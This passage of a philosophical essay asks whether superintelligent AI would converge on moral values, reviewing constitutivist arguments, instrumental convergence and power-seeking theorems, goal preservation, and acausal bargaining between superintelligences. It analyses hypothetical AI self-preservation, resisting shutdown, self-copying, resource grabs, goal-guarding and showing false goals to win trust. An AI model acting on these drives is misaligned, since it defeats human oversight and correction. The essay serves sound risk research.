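Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, had suggested using a proof like this to make advanced AI safe. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an artificial agent with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. Kornai compares the plan to relying on the mathematical proof that a square equal in area to a given circle can't be constructed with only a ruler and compass. No machine will ever do it, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. Kornai thinks that if Gewirth's argument were equally secure, it would override the orthogonality thesis for any AGI able to understand it.

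The comparison with squaring the circle doesn't quite work. The theorem shows that the construction is impossible, but people have still believed they could do it. Gewirth's conclusion is about what an agent must believe to be consistent, so a machine that ignored human rights would be more like an amateur who rejects the theorem than like someone who has squared the circle, except that the machine's plans might succeed. Kornai admits that contradicting oneself is only mildly painful, and that agents live and function in that state all the time.

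He also objects that a group of AGIs might deny that there is any single "I" among them for the argument to apply to. A machine might also accept that it should respect other agents but not count humans as agents. People who believed that goldfish have a memory of three seconds could think of them as little more than automata, and a superintelligence might think of humans the same way.

### What would an ideal agent want?

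The philosopher Michael Smith makes less use of what agents must believe. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, asks what the best possible agent would want. He begins with the observation that some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, but no pebble is better at being a pebble than any other. Smith thinks that agents are like toasters in this respect. An agent uses its beliefs to get what it wants, so a good agent is very good at knowing the world and at realising its final desires. An ideal agent has both abilities to the highest degree. (*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is really Aristotle's approach to ethics in new terminology.)

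So far, an ideal agent could want anything. David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Smith tries to show that Hume was wrong, because the two abilities can conflict. Suppose a widow wants, for its own sake, to believe that her husband was faithful. To be perfect at realising her desires, she has to believe it whether or not it is true. To be perfect at knowing the world, she has to follow the evidence. Smith's solution has four stages:

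1. An ideal agent has an overriding desire not to interfere with its own present ability to know things. This removes the conflict, because the widow will then follow the evidence.
2. Arranging to deceive oneself tomorrow is no better than deceiving oneself today. An ideal agent therefore protects its future ability to know things too.
3. The same reasoning applies to its ability to realise its desires.
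4. An agent can affect its own future beliefs and desires but can't control them directly, and the same is true of its relation to other people's. So an ideal agent also wants not to interfere with other people's abilities, and to help them have such abilities.

Smith calls these the desires to help and not interfere, and he thinks they look very much like morality. For example, a man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it. He leaves her with a false belief about where he will be, and she acts on a desire she has no chance of satisfying.

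If Smith is right, an ideal agent must have certain final goals. The two abilities he starts from are close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, so his argument challenges the orthogonality thesis more directly than Gewirth's does.

A follower of Hume could answer that the abilities compete, as speed and fuel economy do in a car, and that even the best agent has to trade one against the other. Smith replies that we should accept this only if there is no more coherent account of an ideal agent, and he thinks his own is more coherent. But a mind that wants only to count sand faces no such conflict, because it doesn't want to believe anything false and accurate beliefs help it count. Smith has to call it less than ideal because it could have had a desire that conflicted with having accurate beliefs.

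Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, first objects to the assumption that an ideal agent will do what it can to remain ideal. As the philosopher Kathryn Lindeman explains in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Bukoski points out that this isn't generally true of things with a function, since a good missile destroys itself. He also objects to stage 4, because my future self is me and other people aren't. Smith has to explain why that difference doesn't matter without assuming the impartiality he is trying to prove. Finally, Bukoski thinks that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. Smith's earlier work linked a person's reasons to what they would want if they were fully rational, which needn't be the same as what they would want if they were excellent at being an agent.

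Lindeman defends Smith on all three points, though she isn't convinced that his project succeeds in the end. On the last point, she argues that a fully rational agent mustn't depend on luck for its true beliefs about what is worth wanting, so it needs any desire that protects its ability to form them. On the first, she observes that a missile's job ends when it hits the target, while people's deepest desires, such as caring for their families or staying healthy, are never finished. An agent has to keep its abilities for as long as it has a use for them. This is a good reply for humans, but it may not cover a machine whose only goal is to count the sand on one island, because that machine could switch itself off once it had finished.

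Lindeman extends the argument from oneself to other people by appealing to agents' dependence on one another. I might someday need information or help from anyone, so I can be certain of keeping my abilities only if I protect everyone else's. She accepts that most agents are very unlikely ever to need most other people, but says that an ideal agent has to be ready for every possibility. But anyone might also attack me someday, so if remote possibilities count, they seem to support disabling people as well as helping them. And a superintelligence that protects people because it may need them seems to have an instrumental goal, whereas Smith's conclusion was about final goals.

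In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his 1994 account of how we can criticise people's basic desires was wrong, but he still looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Even if he finds one, a superintelligence needn't be an ideal agent. It could be far better than any human at learning and planning while lacking the desires that Smith thinks an ideal agent would have.

### Why be an agent?

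The philosopher David Enoch objects to constitutivism in general. Suppose agents must value other people's freedom. Now imagine a "shmagent", a being that is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever features are supposed to produce this commitment. If someone tells a shmagent that it isn't a real agent, it can ask why it should want to be one. Similarly, someone playing "shmess", a game like chess but with slightly different rules, has no reason to follow the rules of chess unless she has some reason to play chess instead.

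In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch argues that norms built into agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. They could still matter if we had an independent reason to be agents, but then their authority would come from that reason, not from agency itself.

Constitutivists usually answer that agency is inescapable. A chess player can quit the game, but a person who wonders whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. Even deciding to give up agency is an exercise of agency. Some add that the question of what one has reason to do makes sense only from an agent's point of view.

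This is a strong point against a human who claims to have opted out. But a norm may not have authority just because we can't escape it. Someone may be unable to get rid of a lifelong craving for cigarettes, and that doesn't show that smoking is a good idea. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides of the debate have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority, and have therefore overestimated Enoch's objection.

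*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers another defence, which is that constitutivists don't need to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents good reasons to act in certain ways even if a shmagent had no reason to become an agent. This may well save constitutivism as a theory of human reasons, but it offers no reassurance about a superintelligence that turns out to be a shmagent.

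### The existing lion

An old objection to the ontological argument helps show what is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Ontological Argument*, Descartes derived God's existence directly from the idea of a supremely perfect being. *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* includes an answer by the Dutch theologian Johannes Caterus, who gave the example of an "existing lion". Existence is part of that concept, because nobody can think of an existing lion without thinking of it as existing, but it doesn't follow that there are any lions. A concept specifies only what a thing would have to be like to fit it. Kant later developed the same point using the example of a triangle.

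Constitutivists' arguments are about agents. To reach a conclusion about superintelligences, they have to show that every superintelligence would be an agent of the right kind, though not that one will exist. The more they put into the concept of an agent, the harder it is to show that every superintelligence would be one. For example, if we defined agents as beings that respect one another's rights, all agents would certainly respect rights, but we would be quite unsure whether any particular machine was an agent.

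Kornai thinks any AGI will meet Gewirth's conditions just by being an AGI, since it can act for purposes and reason about the results. That seems right in an undemanding sense of "agent". A machine that pursues a goal for years has to form beliefs, compare plans and stick to some of them, and it would become much less capable if it stopped. A constitutivist can fairly say that this much agency is inescapable for any powerful optimiser, meaning any system that is very good at steering the world towards some goal.

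But Gewirth needs more than this for step 4, where the agent has to make claims about what others ought to do. A chess program chooses its moves in order to win and needs electricity to do so, but it doesn't think anyone owes it electricity. A far more powerful optimiser could likewise predict who was likely to cut off its power and try to stop them, without ever judging that they ought not to do it. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency can't force it to extend that right to us.

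Only the early steps of Gewirth's argument, about what an agent needs in order to achieve anything, apply to such a machine. Kornai notes that freedom and well-being overlap with the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A sand-counter that wants to stay in existence and keep control of its own actions has taken Gewirth's first three steps, which may make it more dangerous to people.

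## Do most goals call for the same means?

Agents that want very different things for their own sake may still have reason to do some of the same things, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. An argument for convergence based on these shared means depends only on agents being good at choosing means to their ends, not on moral truths or on commitments that come with being an agent.

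The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated them with a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play once it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it. Extra computing power would help it play, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro also expected such systems to improve their own software, clarify their goals, and protect those goals from change.

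Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are surviving, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use everything it can get to keep checking that there are 32. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or it had something better to do.

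The thesis is about conduct and doesn't imply that final goals converge. Two passengers who want the last seat on a train may be going to different places, and wanting the same seat makes them rivals. Bostrom combines this thesis with the orthogonality thesis and finds the result worrying, because whatever a superintelligence wanted, it would often have a use for the matter and energy that people depend on.

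### One door or the other

A small example shows how someone could predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. A robot stands in front of two doors. If it goes through the left door, it will switch off for good. The right door leads to three rooms, and the robot can choose one and stay there for ever. It can't come back through either door, and it cares only about where it ends up.

Since we don't know what the robot wants, we draw four numbers independently from the same distribution, say between 0 and 1, and treat them as the values it places on being off and on being in each of the three rooms. Each of these four end states is equally likely to have the highest number, and three of them are rooms, so the robot goes right with a probability of 75%. It goes right because more of the things it might want are there, and it needn't fear being off. With a thousand rooms, it would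 go left only about one time in a thousand.

The robot's later choice matters as much as the number of rooms. If it had to accept a room at random, it would be just as likely to prefer the left door as the right one. Gallow proves more generally, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one if we draw its desires at random without favouring any outcome.

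*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves much more general theorems about agents that do get to choose again. It uses Markov decision processes, models with a list of states, a reward for being in each state, and actions that move the agent from one state to another. It defines a state's power as, roughly, the reward an agent could go on to obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, the robot's average reward is 0.5 behind the left door and 0.75 behind the right one, where it can take the best of three.

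The 75% depends on drawing the values evenly. Other ways of producing the robot's goals give very different figures:

| How the robot gets its values | Chance that the right door is best |
|---|---|
| All four values range from 0 to 1 | 75% |
| The value of being off ranges from 0 to 2, the others from 0 to 1 | 37.5% |
| The value of one room ranges from 0 to 2, the others from 0 to 1 | 87.5% |
| The rooms are so alike that the robot values them equally | 50% |
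| Designers make being off the best outcome for nine robots in ten, and the tenth gets an even draw | 7.5% |

(For the second row, the value of being off is above 1 half the time, which beats every room. In the other half it wins one time in four. The left door is therefore best in 62.5% of cases.)

The theorems also cover uneven draws, but only because "most" has an unusual meaning in them. Turner and colleagues start with any distribution over goals and consider every way of swapping which states get which values. The wider range from 0 to 2, for example, could go to being off or to any of the three rooms. One of these four arrangements favours the left door and three favour the right. If the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many arrangements will favour the larger branch as the smaller. The theorems prove this for any starting distribution, but they don't establish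 which arrangement describes a robot that someone has actually built. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad behaviour.

One of their results is that an agent maximising its average reward over the long run will tend to avoid a state it can never leave, such as being shut down, if it could reach several others instead. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. So staying alive is the best strategy for most reward functions, in the theorems' sense of "most", even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't proved, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

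### Why one odd agent isn't a counterexample

We can easily imagine agents that don't want to survive or gather resources, but they don't refute a claim about what most agents would do. Gallow describes one whose only goal is to end its own life, and another that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible and would only be delayed by gathering resources. A claim about most agents allows for such exceptions, just as the example allows for the 25% who go left, including a robot that would rather be off.

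A critic has to show either that the majority doesn't exist or that it comes from an unrealistic way of sampling goals. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them, so we can't just count the goals on each side. To give "most goals" a definite meaning, we have to specify how likely the various goals are or, as Turner and colleagues do, which goals we are comparing.

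So the surviving claim is about most goals, relative to some distribution over goals and some type of situation. We can work out mathematically what follows from a distribution, but which one fits real machines depends on how people train them. Even a real bias may be small. Gallow points out that someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

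### Power and prediction

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state the thesis with as few assumptions about goals as possible. His agents maximise expected utility, which means they weigh the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. He draws their goals at random, favouring no outcome and ruling out no goal except indifference to everything. On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or make them more probable.

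He finds some truth in the thesis. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the agent's control in every direction, the agent will choose it with 100% probability. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it were dead.

This is nearly a "must", but it rarely applies, because most real options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to press one of two buttons. "Remove" lets it choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. "Boost" lets it choose one outcome to raise to a probability of a half, leaving the others at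 a sixth each.

An easily pleased agent, which dislikes only one of the outcomes, should press "remove" because it is then certain to be satisfied. Pressing "boost" would leave a one-in-six chance of the outcome it dislikes. A hard-to-please agent, which wants only one of the outcomes, should press "boost" because that gives it a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome, instead of one in three. Neither button gives more power in a sense that both agents would care about. To predict which button a random agent will press, we need to know which type of agent is more common.

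Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would suit both agents. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts much more about agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they are already content or would have to sacrifice a great deal to try. No human today can get close to absolute power, and people who pursue power usually have to give up other things, such as a quiet private life. A single superintelligence with no serious rivals might face neither limit. If many superintelligences kept one another in check, the thesis would predict much less.

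More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But people with conflicting wishes can't all have absolute power, so a superintelligence that wanted something incompatible with human life would have a reason to take power from us.

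### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power and similar things would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

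Arguments that AI will probably cause a catastrophe through power-seeking need the last claim, and evidence for the other two isn't enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival. Staying on may serve one of an agent's final goals without serving its goals as a whole, so we need to know its goals and how much weight each has. A household robot that wants both to make coffee and to obey its owner may switch itself off when told to, even though it will then make less coffee.

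The informal case for catastrophe is that people will build misaligned AI systems, ones with goals we wouldn't want them to have, and that these systems will seek power over us. Thorstad replies that the danger depends largely on how bad the misalignment is. A machine that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow a government to get some. Some real systems have learned the wrong goal, including one that learned to collect keys when researchers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

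That refusal is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. It suggests that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but Dung's amoral professor could do that too. Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he says that minor misalignment isn't enough and that his opponents have to argue for severe misalignment.

He also doubts that the theorems can fill the gap. Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity, and an agent can want to keep its options open in order to help people. He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states from which the agent can never return. In each state it might count sheep slightly differently. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sensible agent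 would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we have to know which differences the agent cares about, as well as how many states there are. In the fourth row of the table, for example, three rooms that the robot values equally are worth no more to it than one.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged doesn't tell us which values it is likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he assigns to these outcomes, he would prefer to rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most arrangements would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing and moral education didn't shape his values at random. Training doesn't shape an AI's goals at random either. This is a good objection to using the theorems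 as forecasts, though it doesn't show that training will produce good goals.

Thorstad concludes that nobody has yet established the catastrophic claim, but this does not show that it is false. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how much risk they will accept. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Keeping the goals one has

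One item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's final goals unchanged, counts directly against the hope that advanced agents will come to share moral values. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to change its goal to burning them. By the agent's current goal, the change would be a disaster. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping their goals matters even more than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, and a paperclip-maker might not mind its own deletion if a successor carried on making paperclips.

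Dung relied on the same reasoning when he argued that a paperclip-maker would have no motive to change its goal. A benevolent machine would likewise have a reason to stay benevolent. Both would keep learning and revising their plans, but their final goals would remain different. If agents do converge on protecting their goals, their values are less likely to converge. Moral knowledge could still override an agent's reason to keep its goal, though, if such knowledge motivates by itself.

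Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, an agent will soon choose between two prizes, A and B, but it can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose A. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever prize it prefers. It might also care whether its desires change, so there are three possible outcomes: A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, it will keep its desires two times out of three. The reasoning is the same as for the robot and the two doors.

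Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that dropping a goal is irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and leaves the wall unfinished on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She therefore never fails to pursue a goal she has.

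One reply in an online discussion of the paper is that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't get one without keeping the goal. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she may want tomorrow. The reply fails for an agent that only wants to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time, since it loses nothing by switching goals. Omohundro and Bostrom have to assume that superintelligences will judge the future by their present goals. That is a natural way to understand wanting something, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

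Even an agent of that kind would sometimes have a reason to change its final goals. Bostrom gives four exceptions:

- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion.
- Others might care what its goals are, and it might change them to please or frustrate those people.
- Part of its goal might take up a lot of memory and hardly ever affect a decision, so it might delete that part to save space.
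- Others might be able to inspect its goals, and it might change them to make a good impression or to win trust.

These exceptions offer only limited hope of shared moral values. An agent that wants to become compassionate already cares about compassion. If people want a machine to be kind, it has a reason to seem kind, but it has a reason to become kind only if they can tell the difference. The chance to win trust is more promising, because it could lead agents to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. Superintelligences might even agree by treaty to change one another's goals. But when others can see an agent's goals, the agent can also benefit from having much nastier ones. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and lets its enemies see that desire so that they won't attack.

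## Would superintelligences merge their values by bargaining?

Superintelligences that start out with different final goals might still end up with the same ones if they agree to change them as part of a deal. The blogger Scott Alexander took this idea about as far as it will go in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay he published on April Fools' Day 2018. He joked that this is a good date for speculating about God, because you can always say you were only kidding. But other people had proposed most of his ideas in earnest, and the argument is clear enough to test step by step:

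1. Superintelligences that can model one another accurately can make deals without any contact.
2. When two of them want different things, both do better by merging into one agent with a mixture of their goals than by fighting.
3. Every possible universe exists, and in each one a superintelligence eventually takes control.
4. Each of these superintelligences gains by joining a single pact, whose members replace their own values with an average of everyone's.
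5. The members give extra weight to weaker members, because they might have been weak themselves. So the pact maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join. (An agent's utility measures how well things go by the standard of its own goals.)
6. Maximising total utility is the moral law, at least according to utilitarians.

Alexander concludes that there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and "logically necessary superentity" that spans all possible universes and is identical with the moral law. It might reward good people after death by simulating them in a universe it controls.

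Unlike most defenders of convergence, Alexander concludes that something exists, so he needs a premise about existence. He takes it from the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that every universe mathematics can coherently describe is real. Someone who rejects this can still believe that superintelligences in distant parts of one large universe make deals. But the result would then depend on which superintelligences happened to arise there, so it wouldn't be logically necessary.

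### Deals without contact

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Alexander imagines the players in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player thinks of an offer and checks in the simulation whether the other would accept and keep to it. The other does the same, and both can then safely cooperate. People call this acausal trade, because neither player does anything that affects the other.

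If you and I simulate each other, the simulations never end, because mine has to include your simulation of me, which includes my simulation of you, and so on. According to the forum post *acausal normalcy*, agents can avoid this loop by writing proofs about each other instead. So such deals seem possible in principle, at least for programs that can read each other's code. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that even the outcomes of single games between such programs are still counterintuitive and poorly understood.

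*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) relies on similarity between agents, so the agents don't need detailed models of one another. It adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Anyone who replies "C" earns $2 for each of the other nineteen, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. They get $5 each if they all choose D and $38 each if they all choose C. Whatever the others choose, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. But if the players think alike, a player who chooses C has good evidence that the others are choosing it too.

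Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason as we do. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They could either reduce suffering a little more or do a hundred times as much good by the standards of agents elsewhere who want other things. If they choose to help those agents, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping to reduce suffering.

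Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected, and one of the six cooperators had decided by tossing a coin. They were clever people, so cleverness alone evidently doesn't make people reason this way.

### Merging two goals

To show why merging is better than fighting, Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, both can predict that the paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could instead replace themselves with a new AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This would avoid the losses of a war, and the new AI could use each resource for whichever product it suited best.

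Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had proposed such mergers ten years earlier. He compared AIs to companies, which can trade or merge. Merged companies still have to make sure their managers and staff act in the company's interest. AIs could avoid this problem by checking, as they built their successor, that it would pursue their agreed goal. Dai thought any society of AIs might therefore choose to merge into one. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on Alexander's essay, quotes a suggestion that sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds might settle on one compromise between their preferences.

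But it isn't obvious how to average two goals. Suppose the new AI values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, and a piece of metal can become either one. It will make only paperclips, because each piece of metal is worth more that way. The thumbtack maker would never agree to this. To get a 60-40 mix, the two AIs would have to give their successor a more complicated goal, such as keeping to a fixed ratio.

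Within two months, Dai described a harder case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe to be paperclips, another wants at least 60% to be staples, and neither values a smaller share, so an even division would be worthless to both. A successor that simply added their goals together would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two. Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory.

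### How would they divide the gains?

Even when a merger would benefit both sides, they have to agree on its terms. Suppose that a war between the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker would destroy half of all resources, and that each AI values every unit of resources equally. If there were 100 units before the war, the winner would get the remaining 50. With a 60% chance of winning, the paperclip maker can expect 30 units on average, and the thumbtack maker can expect 20. Any peaceful division that gives the paperclip maker between 30 and 80 units is better for both.

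| | Paperclip maker | Thumbtack maker | Product of their gains over war |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected result) | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Division by strength | 60 | 40 | 600 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 55 | 45 | 625 |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 600 |

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product in the last column. In this example, it gives each side what it could expect from war plus half of the 50 units that peace saves.

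All three peaceful divisions are reasonable, and the description of two superintelligences doesn't determine which one they would choose. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) shows that when two players can make their choices depend on each other's, any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing its strategy alone. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a similar theorem for cooperation across a multiverse. He recommends the Nash solution only as a possible focal point, an answer that agents might all pick because it stands out.

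The Nash solution also depends on how bad the alternative to a deal is. The paperclip maker would get 60 units if war destroyed nothing, but 51 if war destroyed 90% of everything. So the weaker side can improve its terms by ensuring that war would ruin both sides. Treutlein shows that when agents choose their threats with bargaining in mind, the deal can leave some of them worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

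An agent may also gain by committing first. If the paperclip maker irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 79 units, the thumbtack maker should give in, because it would get 21 units by doing so and can expect only 20 from a war. But the thumbtack maker could make the same kind of commitment, and if both do, they will fight. (Agents in different universes have no shared clock, so it isn't clear what "first" would mean for them.) They could both refuse to give in to unfair demands, but then they need the same idea of fairness. If the paperclip maker insists on dividing by strength and the thumbtack maker insists on equal shares, they will demand a total of 110 units when there are only 100.

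### Extra weight for the weak

So far, the pact is only among the powerful, and each member's influence depends on what it could take by force. Alexander turns it into something like morality with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. In Oesterheld's version, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The question is whether you should pay once the coin has landed tails.

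Paying now will cost you $100 and bring you nothing. But before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Some decision theorists therefore think an agent should always act on the policy it would have chosen before it learned how things turned out. Alexander applies this idea to a rich person and a poor person. Before either knew who would be rich, both might have wanted whoever became rich to help the other. Similarly, a powerful superintelligence might give weak ones more influence than they could win for themselves, because it would have wanted this if it had been weak.

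The thought experiment is persuasive largely because the prize is a hundred times the cost. Dividing a fixed stock of resources offers no such gain. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks it was equally likely to have been the stronger or the weaker side. If everyone divides by strength, it gets 60 units when stronger and 40 when weaker, an average of 50. If everyone divides equally, it gets 50 either way. An agent that values every extra paperclip as much as the last one has no reason to prefer the equal division.

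People usually care about this kind of insurance. Most would rather have one house for certain than toss a coin for two houses or none. So the argument for helping the weak may work for agents with human-like goals, but intelligence alone isn't enough to make it work.

Agents also have to agree on what they might have been. Oesterheld gives the example of a compromise that counts a beggar's and a millionaire's preferences equally. The millionaire gives up half her resources and gets little in return, so she has a selfish reason to accept only if she judges the deal from before she knew she would be rich. A superintelligence may never have lacked that kind of knowledge about itself. Some agents may also have had no chance of being powerful. Issawiki suggests that an agent that wants to preserve resources might be weak in every universe. If so, a strong agent that helps it here can't expect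 help in return from a powerful version of it elsewhere.

Even if the members agreed to count everyone equally, they would need a common scale for their utilities. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a hundred leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it a hundred times as much influence on the total. One popular remedy is to score each agent's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, but this favours agents that are easy to please. If an agent's only great wish can hardly ever come true, the total will nearly always rise more when the pact serves somebody else. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by rescaling utilities in this way, because it can leave an agent worse off than it would be with no deal.

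The result still wouldn't be quite what utilitarians have in mind, because they think a mouse's suffering matters for its own sake, and a mouse can't join a pact. Alexander suggests that humans might one day build a superintelligence that joins, or might be given provisional membership for good behaviour. Mice would be protected only if some members cared about them. If most members wanted something strange or cruel, the pact would promote that too.

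### Who would join?

Alexander thinks that joining the pact is always better than staying out, even for a selfish agent. But a selfish agent would do best if everyone else adopted the average values while it kept its own. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same problem among people, who would each rather that others paid for a shared good. So an agent has a selfish reason to join only if its decision is linked to those of the others, because the others can predict it or because the agents think alike.

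Some agents wouldn't accept this link as a reason. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause, and nothing anyone does here causes anything in another universe. The theory has support among professional philosophers. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of them gave its answer to Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20% gave the rival answer.

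Oesterheld explains why a superintelligence that used causal decision theory would stay out of the pact, however much it improved itself. If someone is going to copy it tomorrow, it has a reason to rewrite itself to be cooperative today, because this will cause its copies to cooperate. But it has no such reason when the other agents' choices don't depend on anything it will do.

An agent's goals can also keep it out of the bargain. Bostrom's sand-counter cares only about one island, so nobody in another universe can do anything for it. It would gain nothing by giving up part of its goal, even if it reasoned perfectly and accepted every idea in Alexander's essay. Since such an agent is possible, the claim that every superintelligence must join is false.

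Agents that do want to cooperate may prefer a smaller group. Suppose the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker stop fighting and use the metal they save, while a third agent wants all metal left in the ground. The third agent was better off when they were at war, and the other two may do better with a deal that excludes it. Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution for the whole group is sometimes unstable, because some members could all do better by leaving and making their own deal.

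The members would also have to decide whom to count. Issawiki points out that if every individual has an equal say, agents can gain influence by producing more individuals. If each universe has one representative, it matters whether a single superintelligence controls it, since several might be competing there.

Agents that did join would still bring their original goals to the bargain. Oesterheld warns that people shouldn't stop worrying about what an AI wants just because it will later compromise. Suppose a thousand equally powerful civilisations each build an AI, and all the AIs adopt the average of their goals. Each civilisation then determines a thousandth of the goals of each of the thousand AIs, so its choice of goals matters as much as it would without the compromise.

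### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) makes a much more tentative proposal in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The "cosmic host" is his name for whoever's preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. For example, if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

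Bostrom is less confident that the host has any norms, and claims only that it may. Its members might be united, indifferent to one another or in conflict. If they do have shared norms, these could have arisen in several ways:

- Societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might tend towards the same values.
- AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals might nearly all go wrong in the same direction.
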